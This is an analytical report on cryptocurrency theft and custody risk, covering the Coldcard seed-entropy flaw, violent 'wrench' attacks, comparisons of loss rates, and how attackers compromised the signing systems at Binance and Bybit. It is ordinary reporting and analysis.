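Owners can lose their coins even when they haven't fallen for phishing or had a backup stolen. Jonathan Goodman kept his Coldcard, a signing device that the Canadian company Coinkite makes for security-conscious users, in a safety deposit box and never connected it to the internet. On the evening of July 29, 2026, thieves emptied all three of his wallets in seven minutes and took $1.6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Hackers Hit Bitcoin’s Safest Hiding Place in Ongoing Attack* (2026).

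The thieves could work out the key without the device. A wallet creates a seed phrase from random numbers, and the seed is only as hard to guess as those numbers are. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains what went wrong. The Coldcard has a chip that produces true randomness from physical noise. Its software also included a library from another project, which contained a generator that only imitates randomness. That generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting values. After Coinkite reorganized its code in March 2021, new seeds came from the software generator.

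Coinkite had meant to switch off the imitation generator by setting an option to zero. A safety check was supposed to stop the build if anything was wrong, but it tested only whether the option existed, not its value. Both generators had the same name in the code, so the software built without an error. Reviewers confirmed that the good generator was in the finished program, but they didn't check that the part that makes seeds was using it.

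A Coldcard seed should have at least 128 bits of randomness, or about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. Older models instead computed seeds from facts about the device and its clock, which Coinkite estimates left about 40 bits, or around a trillion possibilities. A thief can generate all of those seeds on ordinary hardware, work out the matching addresses and look them up on the public ledger, so one search finds every vulnerable owner. Newer models mixed in some randomness from other chips and had about 72 bits, which makes the search about four billion times longer but is still far below 128.

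The first wave of thefts emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026). By August 3 there had been four waves, and Fortune (2026) put the total at about 1,816 bitcoins from more than 5,200 addresses. Installing the corrected software doesn't repair an old seed, so owners have to create a new one and move their coins to it before thieves take them.

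This is a clear case of correlated failure. Thousands of strangers who had each taken trouble to avoid depending on a company all depended on the same few lines of code. Publishing the code didn't protect them, even though anyone could have read the faulty lines for more than five years. Coinkite assumes that the thieves used AI to find the bug, though it has offered no proof. A few weeks before the thefts, Coinkite had asked one of the best available AI models to review the code, and the model missed the bug.

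### Violence

A thief who can't get at the key can threaten the person who has it. Crypto owners call this a wrench attack, after a cartoon in which two criminals ignore a victim's encryption and plan to hit him with a $5 wrench until he gives up the password. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024), the first thorough academic study of these attacks, found 105 of them in news stories published between December 2014 and October 2023, including 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings, 23 robberies and 6 murders. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the outcome of the other six is unknown. About a quarter of the attacks happened when people met in person to trade coins.

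Ordekian and colleagues also interviewed ten people, who described 11 more attacks. In one, a victim in a pub repaid a stranger in bitcoin for a round of beer. The stranger saw the balance on the victim's phone, stabbed the victim and ran off with the phone. Victims had reported only two of the 11 attacks to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as crypto owners and attract more attackers. If most victims behave this way, the news stories cover a small part of the problem, but ten interviews are too few to estimate what share they cover.

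The study found no relationship between experience with security and becoming a victim. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, since well-known experts are also more visible targets, but it is consistent with attackers using violence to get the coins. In January 2025, kidnappers cut off a finger of a co-founder of Ledger, whose business is making keys hard to steal (Fortune, 2025). Two of the robberies in the news failed because the victims kept their coins at exchanges instead of holding the keys themselves. The exchanges delayed large withdrawals for 24 hours, which gave the victims time to cancel.

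Attacks have since become more common. According to Chainalysis figures in The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026), attackers took a record $58 million in 2025 and more than $30 million in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure is about 8% of the value Chainalysis counted as stolen from personal wallets that year. France has been hit hardest, with 30 publicly known cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 19 in all of 2025. More than 40% of the French attacks targeted relatives or acquaintances of the owner. Chainalysis thinks the most likely cause is a leak. A tax official near Paris allegedly sold files containing wealthy crypto owners' addresses and holdings, which the owners could not have prevented by guarding their keys more carefully.

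The attackers are also failing more often. They got paid in 26% of attempts in the first half of 2026, down from 67% in 2024. Chainalysis believes the rate fell because of an influx of less selective criminals.

Another security company, CertiK, confirms losses of $40.9 million for 2025 in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, less than Chainalysis found. But CryptoSlate's *IRL crypto threats* (2026) cites a CertiK figure of more than $100 million for the first four months of 2026 alone. That is several times what Chainalysis found in six months. Chainalysis reaches $107 million only by adding failed attempts, unpaid ransoms and money that was later frozen or recovered, so CertiK may be counting some of those. Both companies say their figures are too low.

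### What users get wrong

Surveys can find losses that don't show up on the ledger. For *The Other Side of the Coin*, Krombholz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 990 bitcoin users and found that 22% had lost money through security breaches or their own mistakes. About half of those who had lost bitcoins blamed themselves, according to a passage from the study that Keuper quotes. This suggests that carelessness is at least as important as crime. But 46% of the users kept at least some coins with web-based services, so some of the losses probably happened at exchanges. The survey also predates many of today's wallets.

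*Bits Under the Mattress* (Abramova et al., 2021) surveyed 395 people and sorted them into three groups by how they felt about risk. "Cypherpunks" were confident in their skills and didn't feel vulnerable. "Hodlers", named after a misspelling of "holding", were competent but worried. "Rookies" doubted that they could protect themselves. Almost 40% of the hodlers and 18% of the rookies had had a key stolen, while the cypherpunks had mostly avoided it. Counting only the hodlers and rookies, at least around 70 people, or 18% of everyone surveyed, had had a key stolen.

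The cypherpunks' skills may have protected them, but the groups depend partly on how vulnerable people feel. Someone who has had a key stolen will naturally feel more vulnerable, so the theft may have put people among the hodlers rather than the other way round. Hodlers also had more to steal, since a quarter of them owned over $100,000 in crypto, compared with about one in seven of the others. As with most surveys of crypto owners, nobody knows how representative the sample is.

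Smaller studies help explain the mistakes. Mai and colleagues asked 29 users to draw how they thought cryptocurrency worked and found major misconceptions about what keys do and how to look after them. Wallet programs did little to correct these. Thinking of a key as a password probably causes some of the trouble. Someone who forgets a password can usually get a new one by email, but *A first look at the usability of bitcoin key management* (2018) points out that people who manage their own keys can't recover them this way. The word "key" may also mislead people, since a locksmith can let someone who loses a house key back in. In Abramova and colleagues' survey, rookies rated their confidence in explaining the difference between a private and a public key at 3.2 out of 5.

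### What a careful holder can and can't prevent

An owner can avoid most ordinary losses with simple habits. Keeping two paper or metal copies of the seed phrase in separate places protects against losing it in a fire or a house move. The owner can test a copy by restoring the wallet from it before depositing much crypto. An owner who never types the phrase into a computer or saves it online is safe from a breach like LastPass's. Reading each request on the signing device before approving it, and refusing unlimited approvals, stops many phishing attacks. Ordekian and colleagues' interviewees mostly recommended not telling people that you own crypto.

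These habits wouldn't have saved Goodman, but a less common one, adding dice rolls when creating the seed, would have. Coinkite says the flaw doesn't endanger owners who added at least 50 private rolls, because those alone supply about 129 bits of randomness. Mai and colleagues had recommended automating key creation as far as possible. That is probably still right for most people, but in this case the automated part failed.

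The other protection was a strong passphrase, an extra secret that the owner adds to the seed phrase. It also protects against a burglar who finds the paper copy. But an owner who forgets the passphrase loses the coins, even with the seed phrase in hand. The wallet can't warn the owner about a typo, because every passphrase is valid and a mistyped one opens a different, empty wallet. Dividing a key among several people or places also makes theft harder but adds more pieces to lose.

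Researchers have proposed many ways to recover a lost key without trusting a company. *SoK* (2026), a review of these schemes, found that several had never been tested with users. For now, an owner who wants protection from both theft and loss needs a backup that a thief can't use and that the owner or an heir can still understand in twenty years.

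## Does spreading ownership lower total losses?

Thieves stole about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly four-fifths of it from exchanges and other services rather than from people who held their own keys. That may be because self-custody is safer or because services had more to steal. Theft figures also leave out losses from lost keys and bankruptcies.

### One theft can decide the year

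Crypto thefts totaled $3.41 billion in 2025, almost the same as the $3.38 billion in 2024, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). But personal wallets' share of the stolen value rose from 7.3% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, then fell to about 20% in 2025. Changes in the risk of holding your own keys are very unlikely to explain such large swings.

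A few very large thefts cause most of these swings. Three attacks made up 69% of what services lost in 2025, and the largest theft was over 1,000 times the size of the median one, according to the Chainalysis review in Asia Times. Without that largest theft, $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the personal share for 2025 would have been 37% instead of 20%, although individuals would have lost the same amount.

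The figures for 2026 are even more lopsided. On October 29, thieves took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft ever (Chainalysis, *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026). The security company CertiK put the year's losses at about $9.2 billion by the end of October (品傳媒, *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元*, 2026). November added $268 million (Rivas, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, 2026), though half of that was stolen from a French bank. That brings the total to about $9.5 billion. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* implies a slightly lower total of about $8.7 billion by October 30.

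There is no full-year figure yet for thefts from personal wallets, but three partial figures give a rough minimum of $512 million. That is about 5% of the year's total, or 17% if Binance is excluded from the total. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) counted $306 million in publicly disclosed thefts from individual wallets in the first half of the year. The Coldcard thefts added about $116 million. *Crypto survived cybersecurity awareness month… just* (Harrison, 2026) reported that thieves used spyware to take another $90 million from owners of Ledger devices in October.

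Personal losses have outliers too. One phishing attack accounts for about 92% of the $306 million in personal losses that Sypalo and Syrotin report. If that attack had failed, the personal share of losses in the first half of 2026 would have been 2% instead of 23%.

### How much each side had to lose

A loss rate is the amount lost divided by the amount held. The best source for the amount held is *Navigating Bitcoin Storage*, published by River, an American company that sells bitcoin and stores it for customers. It estimates that people held more than $800 billion worth of bitcoin in self-custody in 2025. Its other figures imply a price of about $120,000 per coin, which puts the total at roughly 6.7 million coins.

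Exchanges hold much less. Crypto Potato's *One in Six BTC on Centralized Exchanges Despite FTX Collapse* (2026) puts their holdings at nearly 3 million coins, and figures in Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* imply about 3.3 million. River estimates that exchanges have 35% of the bitcoin that companies hold for others. Specialized custodians that serve investment funds and other institutions hold most of the rest. If exchanges have 3 million coins, all custodians, including exchanges, have about 8.6 million.

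The theft figures cover every cryptocurrency, but the holdings figures cover only bitcoin. Bitcoin made up 60.6% of the value of all coins in November 2026, according to the price ticker on Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Reach $8.7B in 2026, Outpacing Revenue* (2026). If people split their other coins between custodians and self-custody in the same proportion as their bitcoin, dividing the bitcoin holdings by 0.606 gives the total for all coins. For 2025, total self-custody holdings were therefore $800 billion ÷ 0.606, or about $1.32 trillion. Thieves took $713 million of that, which is 0.05%, or 54 cents for every $1,000.

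The table repeats this calculation for the other cases, using a price of about $71,500 per coin for 2026. The last two columns both show the total stolen from services, divided by exchanges' holdings in one and by all custodians' holdings in the other.

| Stolen per $1,000 held | Self-custody | Exchanges only | All custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.54 | $4.50 | $1.60 |
| 2025 without Bybit | $0.54 | $2.00 | $0.70 |
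| 2026 to November 30 | $0.65 | $25 | $8.90 |
| 2026 without Binance | $0.65 | $7.20 | $2.50 |

Self-custody has the lowest loss rate in every row, but the gap is less certain than it looks. In 2024, individuals lost $1.5 billion and services lost about $1.9 billion. If coins were divided the same way that year, self-custody and custodians as a whole had almost identical loss rates.

The custodian columns are also too high, because "services" include automated lending and trading programs that aren't custodians in the usual sense. Two of the three largest thefts in the first half of 2026 were from such programs. In September, a software bug cost the Liquid Network, a payment system built on bitcoin, $320 million, according to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026). That loss doesn't clearly belong in either column.

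The estimates of holdings are just as rough. CoinGlass' *Most Bitcoin Still Belongs to Individuals, but Institutions Are Catching Up* cites a River estimate that individuals own 13.8 million coins, including those in exchange accounts. Subtracting the 3 million on exchanges leaves as many as 10.8 million in self-custody, which would cut the 2025 loss rate for self-custody to about 33 cents. But the count of personal thefts is a lower bound, and if the true amount stolen was three times as high, self-custody and custodians as a whole had the same loss rate in 2025.

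### Adding lost keys and bankruptcies

River conservatively estimates that 1.57 million bitcoins are permanently lost, mostly by people who held their own keys, and that 98% of those losses happened before 2020. That leaves about 31,000 coins lost in the six years since, or 5,200 a year. Dividing this by 6.7 million coins adds 78 cents per $1,000 to self-custody's losses, which brings its 2025 total to about $1.30. That is close to the $1.60 for all custodians but well below the $4.50 for exchanges.

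The estimate of 5,200 coins a year is almost certainly too low, because estimates based on dormant coins miss recent losses. If owners really lose 7,000 a year, which is not much more, self-custody does as badly as custodians as a whole did in 2025. For self-custody to do as badly as exchanges alone, owners would have to lose about 27,000 a year, or one coin in 250. That is possible, but no one has measured how many they lose.

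Losses since 2009 show a similar pattern. River estimates that owners and exchanges have together lost more than 3 million bitcoins, so exchanges account for at least 1.4 million, nearly as many as lost keys do. But a coin that someone threw away in 2010, when it was worth a few cents, counts as much in this total as one that FTX lost in 2022.

Theft totals also leave out most of the damage from custodian failures like that of Celsius. River estimates that customers lost 158,000 bitcoins to insolvencies and insider theft in 2022. Exchanges and funds together held around 4 million at the time, according to Blockworks' *30% of bitcoin's supply is held by centralized entities*, so customers lost about 4% of their coins in one year.

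If a year like 2022 comes once every six years, the average loss is about $6.60 per $1,000 a year. Customers of FTX and Celsius later got back enough to buy roughly a fifth to a quarter of their coins, which lowers the average loss to about $5. That is still more than hackers took from exchanges in 2025, even with Bybit included. On this evidence, the people running the company were a bigger risk to customers than outside thieves.

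Customers also don't bear the cost of every theft from a custodian. Bybit covered its losses, and Binance's chief executive said that the company had already replaced 90% of the stolen assets and would pay for the rest itself. So customers mainly lose the $5 or so from insolvency and insider theft, plus any thefts the companies don't cover. For self-custody to be as costly, owners would have to lose around 30,000 coins a year, about six times River's estimate. This is only a guess, but self-custody seems to have lost less per coin so far.

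### The same average loss, spread differently

Even if both arrangements had the same loss rate, they would fail in different ways. Suppose one custodian holds $1 billion and has a 1% chance each year of losing all of it. The expected loss, meaning the average over many years, is $10 million a year. If 100 people instead hold $10 million each, with the same 1% risk, on average one of them loses everything each year, so the expected loss is still $10 million a year.

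If N holders share a total V equally and each fails with probability p, the expected loss is N × p × (V/N). The Ns cancel, leaving pV, which is also the expected loss for one custodian with the same probability of failure.

Spreading ownership lowers the chance of losing everything at once. If each holder has a probability p of failing in a given year, and failures are independent, that chance falls from p with one custodian to p^N with N holders. When p is 1%, it is 1 in 10,000 for two holders and 1 in 10^200, effectively zero, for 100. But small losses become common. The chance of a year without any loss falls from 99% with one custodian to 37% with 100 holders.

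Spreading coins among 100 people leaves each of them with the same 1% chance of losing everything that each customer of the custodian had. It benefits anyone who cares about total losses, such as an insurer or a government worried about a crash.

These calculations depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose they all use the same wallet software, and thieves have a 0.1% chance each year of finding a flaw in it and emptying every wallet. Separate mistakes make up the rest of each holder's 1% risk. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the chance of losing everything rises to about 1 in 1,000. Adding more holders doesn't lower that chance, because the flaw would affect every wallet whether there were a hundred holders or a million.

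| $1 billion held by | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian, 1% risk | $10 million | 1 in 100 |
| 100 holders, 1% risk, independent | $10 million | 1 in 10^200 |
| 100 holders, 1% risk, a tenth of it shared | $10 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 holders, 1% risk, all of it shared | $10 million | 1 in 100 |
| 100 less skilled holders, 3% risk, independent | $30 million | 1 in 10^152 |

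The last row shows that if inexperience makes ordinary people three times as likely as a professional to lose their coins, spreading ownership triples the expected loss. Spreading ownership still rules out a total loss, but in 95 years out of 100, at least one person loses all their coins.

Smaller holdings can also lower the risk. A gang might spend a year and a million dollars getting into a company that holds $1 billion, but it wouldn't do that for one person's $10,000. This protection disappears when the same attack works on everybody, because the thieves can then steal from many small holders at once. Coldcard owners had this problem. Spreading ownership therefore works best when the holders use different tools.

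### How independent are real failures?

Shared flaws have so far done limited damage in self-custody. The Coldcard thieves took less than 0.03% of the coins in self-custody, because most owners don't use a Coldcard. The Binance theft was about 55 times as large in dollars. But if a device that guarded a tenth of all self-custodied bitcoin had a similar flaw, almost $50 billion would be at risk at 2026 prices.

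Custodians don't fail independently either. FTX and Celsius both collapsed in 2022, when falling prices led customers everywhere to ask for their coins back. Large exchanges also face the same attackers. TRM Labs attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea, and five of those thefts, including ones from the exchanges Binance, Bybit and Bitget, account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen. Moving coins from one big exchange to five would help less than the formula suggests if the same hackers are attacking all five.

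Large, rare losses also make it hard to estimate a custodian's risk. Chainalysis counted $22.34 billion in hacks from the start of 2021 to October 29, 2026, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89% Chainalysis：單起平均達1.86億美元* (2026). The total almost certainly includes Binance, because the amount attributed to North Korea is nearly double what Chainalysis thought the country had stolen by the end of 2025. That averages $3.8 billion a year, but the same calculation a day earlier would have given about $2.7 billion. A custodian with a clean ten-year record may be very safe, or may just not have had a large loss yet.

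### Fewer catastrophes, or more victims on their own?

Supporters of spreading ownership can point out that no known theft from self-custody comes close in size to those from Binance or Bybit. A single failure at a big exchange can frighten customers of other exchanges and push down prices for people who had nothing to do with it. It can also give one attacker an enormous sum. TRM Labs estimates that North Korea took $7.4 billion in 2026, 85% of all the value hackers stole. Stealing that much from thousands of separate owners with different wallets would be much harder. The loss rates are flawed, but they don't suggest that the many small losses in self-custody add up to more than the few large ones at custodians.

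The argument for custodians is that they can absorb losses their customers would otherwise bear. Most people whose personal wallets were robbed in 2025 had no company to refund them. Bybit lost about twice as much as all of them combined, yet its customers kept their balances. A loss that a rich company can absorb does less harm than the same loss divided among families who can't afford it. This argument is strongest when the custodian is solvent and honest, but customers can misjudge that, as FTX's did.

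The loss rates are also per coin rather than per person, and a few wealthy, careful owners may hold most of the coins in self-custody, which would keep the rate low even if beginners often lost everything. River estimates that more than 100 million people keep bitcoin on exchanges, but there is no good count of people who hold their own keys, so the chance that an ordinary owner gets robbed is unknown.

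That matters for anyone who wants to move those 100 million people to self-custody. The people who hold their own keys today mostly chose to, and many of them enjoy doing so. River encourages self-custody but thinks much of the world isn't ready for it, given how many people struggle to remember their passwords. If newcomers were three or four times as likely to lose their coins as current owners, most of self-custody's apparent advantage could disappear.

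## How do professionally guarded funds get stolen?

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing a private key. They broke into three engineers' computers and from there reached the software that signs the exchange's payments, which then sent them the money. The thefts from the exchanges Bybit in February 2025 and Bitget in September 2026 appear to have worked in similar ways. As far as outsiders can tell, the attackers targeted the people, devices and programs that request signatures instead of taking the keys.

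### A download, a job interview and three engineers

Most of what outsiders know about the Binance theft comes from a post-mortem the company published on November 3, which *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length. The account begins in June, when an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search advertisement while setting up an AI coding assistant. He downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software on Macs.

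Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and changed his passwords and access tokens. Binance seems to have carried out this standard response properly. But the attackers had already learned what his job was and who worked with him, and a company can't change those facts as easily as a password.

Their next target was another engineer, who was looking for a new job, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, someone claiming to be a project director at a company that didn't exist contacted him on a genuine recruitment site. He went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. One interviewer shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. The interviewers then asked him to download a coding test, which he did on his work computer. Malware hidden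 in the test ran as he set it up, and Binance's security software didn't detect it.

On October 20 the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to break into the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, and on his replacement computer they found an access token that turned out to be worth billions of dollars. It wasn't a key to any coins, but it let its holder start new programs inside Binance's systems.

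Neither Muncaster nor Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, explains what the AI tool was for or how the attackers got from it to other people's computers. They may have tricked a model into acting for them, or the tool may just have had access to many machines. Only the first would be a weakness specific to AI, so the difference matters to anyone building such a tool.

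### Binance's own software signed the payments

On the afternoon of October 29, the attackers logged on to the third engineer's computer. Over nearly three hours, they used the stolen token to start their own program inside Binance's systems. From there they could reach the signing service, which signs payments with Binance's keys.

No person could check every request to a service this busy. The hot wallet at the center of the theft had already processed more than 31 million transactions (Donnelly, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, 2026). The service has to trust requests that come from the right place, and the attackers had found a way to send theirs from there. The transfers also bypassed Binance's usual withdrawal process (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026), so any checks in that process probably never ran.

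Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted a few hours after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. Consistent with this, TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) points to a break-in at the signing infrastructure, and a lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attackers had "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money".

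For the first few minutes, this made little practical difference, since the network accepts any valid signature. But a thief with a copy of the key can keep signing from anywhere. These attackers needed Binance's software for each new signature, so they had a strong reason to get one that would make the others unnecessary.

### Why pausing withdrawals didn't stop the theft

The first transfers were worth almost $400 million, and Greig reports that they set off an alert. Binance's staff had begun to investigate when another $1.4 billion in bitcoin was transferred out. The table combines times from Muncaster, Donnelly and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

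| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:15–19:56 | The attackers start their own program inside Binance's systems |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five hot wallets send the attackers 233 million XRP, a widely traded coin |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion from Binance's largest Ethereum hot wallet |
| 21:29 | Binance posts that customers' funds are safe |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer goes through |
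| 00:10 | Binance finishes canceling the attackers' permission over one of the wallets |

TRM Labs estimates that the thieves took $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance's preliminary estimate is $6.34 billion, and the small differences between published totals probably come from the prices used. Probably no team could have found the cause and agreed on a response in 20 minutes. But the thefts continued for more than three hours after that, and Binance has given a reason.

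Normally, each payment from an Ethereum wallet needs its own signature. In May 2025 Ethereum added a feature that lets a wallet give a program standing permission to move its contents. Developers meant it for conveniences such as combining ten payments into one. The attackers got Binance's signing service to grant this permission to a program they had written. At 20:24 the program took 64 kinds of asset out of the wallet in a single transaction, without needing Binance to sign it.

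The permission made two obvious emergency measures ineffective. Suspending withdrawals stops payments through the exchange's withdrawal system, which the attackers' program didn't use. Donnelly points out that changing the wallet's keys doesn't help either, because the permission lasts until the original key signs a cancellation.

Binance couldn't get that cancellation signed quickly. Radar Digital explains that the company used a distributed signing system, in which no single private key could cancel the permission immediately. Such systems generally divide signing among several machines, so that a thief who breaks into one doesn't get a usable key. Binance had no procedure for revoking a permission with its system, so it had to develop one during the theft. Greig reports that the company admitted losing valuable time this way.

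The distributed system may well have protected the keys, but Binance had no plan for someone else giving the orders while the keys were safe. Exchanges had known about the Ethereum feature for over a year, so Binance could have written and rehearsed a cancellation procedure.

A rehearsed procedure would probably have saved only a minority of the money, because most of it left so early, but that could still have been a large sum. Donnelly describes two transfers after the main one, of $780 million and $43 million, from a second account whose only rule was to accept instructions from the wallet the attackers now controlled. If a faster cancellation had prevented just those two transfers, it would have saved about 13% of the total. Binance's own routine operations also kept paying money into the compromised wallet.

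Binance's early statements were less accurate than its later ones. On October 30 it said the unauthorized transfers had stopped once it paused withdrawals (Poireault, 2026, *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist*). According to Radar Digital's summary of the post-mortem, the pause didn't prevent all of them. Binance also first suspected a single engineer's laptop, then found further points of entry. Its November account is more detailed but still preliminary. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the attackers had used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Sabin, 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*), so some evidence may be permanently lost. Binance plans to have independent experts review its findings.

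### Was it sophisticated or careless?

Teng said the theft was a "months-long campaign" and didn't result from one mistake. The post-mortem supports him on the length of the campaign and the number of steps, though a company that has just lost $6.3 billion has an interest in describing its attackers as brilliant.

Muncaster also quotes a critic, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra. Reguly thinks it is unsurprising that employees interview for other jobs on company time, and that companies should control what a work laptop can download and run. He concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work. Developers run unfamiliar code all day, so a coding test is good cover for malware.

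These views are compatible. The attackers needed a work laptop that would run a stranger's code, a tool that could reach other employees' computers, a powerful token on one of those computers, and a signing service that would accept a new program's requests. Connecting all four took skill and patience, but each was an ordinary weakness, and fixing any one of them would probably have stopped or slowed the theft. The wallet also held more than $2.5 billion, which is a lot to keep where software can release it without human approval.

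### Bybit's approvers saw a false payment

Bybit had a person in charge of approving large payments and kept its keys offline, both natural responses to the Binance theft, but it still lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025. According to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* (2025), that was nearly double the roughly $800 million it linked to North Korean thefts in all of 2024.

The coins were in a multi-signature cold wallet, so several people had to approve each payment. That day they were making a routine transfer to a wallet for everyday use. They prepared and reviewed it on a website run by Safe, an outside company whose multi-signature wallet is popular with crypto firms. Safe's own investigation found that the attackers had broken into one of its developers' computers. From there, the attackers altered the website so that it behaved differently for Bybit.

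Bybit's approvers, including its chief executive, saw a routine transfer on their screens and signed. Their signing devices had received a different request, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices showed some of the real request, but as technical data that few people could have interpreted. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) attributes the theft to a compromised signing interface.

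No person looked at the Binance payments, while several people looked at Bybit's but were shown a false payment by the website they used. Another approver using the same website would have seen the same false payment. Human approval protects against a false request only if the approver can see what the key is about to sign without relying on the system that prepared the request.

Keeping the keys offline didn't help either, because the approvers themselves used them to sign the bad request. Requests to sign with offline keys are routine, since exchanges refill their hot wallets from cold ones.

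### The same tricks in other thefts

Bitget lost $387 million in September 2026, about five weeks before the Binance theft. Donnelly writes that it happened "the same way", and TRM Labs also counts it as an infrastructure compromise, meaning the thieves broke into the systems around the coins. There is much less evidence for this than for Binance or Bybit. If the same group was responsible, it was probably working on both exchanges at once, since the fake interviews at Binance also took place in September. The attackers may already have been inside Binance by the time its security team could learn from the Bitget theft.

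In May 2024 the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost about $308 million. The FBI explained that December that a North Korean hacker had posed as a recruiter and sent a "pre-employment test" containing malicious code to an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software. The hackers then impersonated that employee and probably altered a genuine payment request from someone at DMM. This warning had been public for nearly two years when an engineer at Binance downloaded a coding test from people he believed were recruiters.

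Hackers can also apply for jobs themselves. Sabin reports that Pindrop Security, which sells tools for detecting fake voices and video, found that North Koreans made up 1 in 343 job applicants across its customers last year and 1 in 47 this year. Pindrop benefits if employers worry about this, and its customers may be unusually attractive targets, so the figures may not be typical of all companies. Most of these applicants seem to want a salary under a false identity, but an impostor who is hired starts with some of the access that the Binance attackers spent months trying to get.

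In all these cases, the keys were easier to secure than the people and systems that request signatures. An exchange can keep its keys in a few well-protected places that rarely change. Signature requests, however, come from engineers who change jobs, laptops that need new software every week, outside suppliers, and internal tools that somebody set up to save time. The exchange can't lock these away because it needs them every day, and a request from any of them may look legitimate. An attacker who finds the keys well guarded therefore has good reason to try to get a fraudulent request signed instead.

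At Mt. Gox, by contrast, the thieves allegedly took the private keys. Exchanges may have since protected their keys so much better that attackers moved on to the approval process, but a handful of cases can't establish a trend. Hackers still got hold of keys in the 2022 theft of more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. TRM Labs classifies Ronin, Binance and Bybit alike as infrastructure compromises, so that label doesn't show whether anyone stole a key.

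### The case against North Korea

Within hours of the Binance theft, TRM Labs attributed it "with high confidence" to TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government (Associated Press, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*, 2026). Two other companies that trace crypto payments, Chainalysis and Elliptic, reached the same conclusion. That weekend the FBI and other American agencies also blamed TraderTraitor, which the FBI had already held responsible for the Bybit theft.

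North Korea denies responsibility. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation "absurd" on November 2 and said it was meant to damage the country's image. She said her government opposes all malicious acts in cyberspace. No court has ruled on who was responsible.

The attribution to North Korea is probably right. Several organizations with access to different evidence agree on it, and United Nations investigators have been documenting North Korean crypto thefts for years. But the organizations aren't fully independent, since they all study the same public ledgers. TRM Labs also based its attribution partly on the theft's resemblance to earlier North Korean heists, including Bybit, so that resemblance shouldn't count as a separate finding about how the group works. Other attackers may use different methods.

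An attacker's identity matters to an exchange planning its defenses mainly because it affects how patient the attacker is likely to be. A government that needs foreign currency can pay a team to spend five months on one company. A private gang might do the same if it stood to gain billions of dollars.

### The attacks that failed

Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. According to Greig, these included fake job offers, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and malicious video-call software. Companies rarely publish how many attacks they stop. Without that count, Binance's record for the year would show only one attack, which was catastrophic.

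A large exchange has little room for error. Suppose it faces 58 attacks in a year and has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the attacks are independent, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^58, or about 56%, which leaves about a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. Raising the chance of stopping each attack to 99.9% would cut that to about 6%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, as they did from the infection Binance caught in June. The total may also mix very different attempts, such as a recruiter's message that an engineer ignored and malware that had already reached a laptop. And it leaves out any attempt that failed without anybody noticing.

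An exchange can also stop a theft once the attackers are inside. After the fake interview in September, the attackers still had to reach two more engineers, find the token and get to the signing service, which took them until October 29. Binance could have caught them at any point in those weeks. An exchange that blocks 99% of attempted break-ins and catches half of the remaining intruders before they reach its wallets is as safe as one that blocks 99.5% and catches none of the rest. Past a certain point, finding intruders who are already inside may be easier than keeping all of them out.

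TRM Labs says North Korea's best hacking teams carry out a small number of precisely targeted operations each year, which seems inconsistent with 57 attempts on one company. But TRM Labs mostly studies thefts, which leave a trail on public ledgers, unlike failed job interviews. There may be few thefts each year because the hackers choose their targets carefully, or because defenders stop most attempts.

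The big thefts show that attackers can get past offline keys, divided keys and human approval, but this gap in the evidence means we can't tell how often those protections work. An exchange whose approver noticed something odd and refused to sign has little reason to announce it, and an announcement might help the next attacker. The known cases therefore help explain how defenses fail but are poor evidence about which ones to choose. If Binance published an account of how it caught the other 57, that would help.

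## Does dividing control among several keys or people help?

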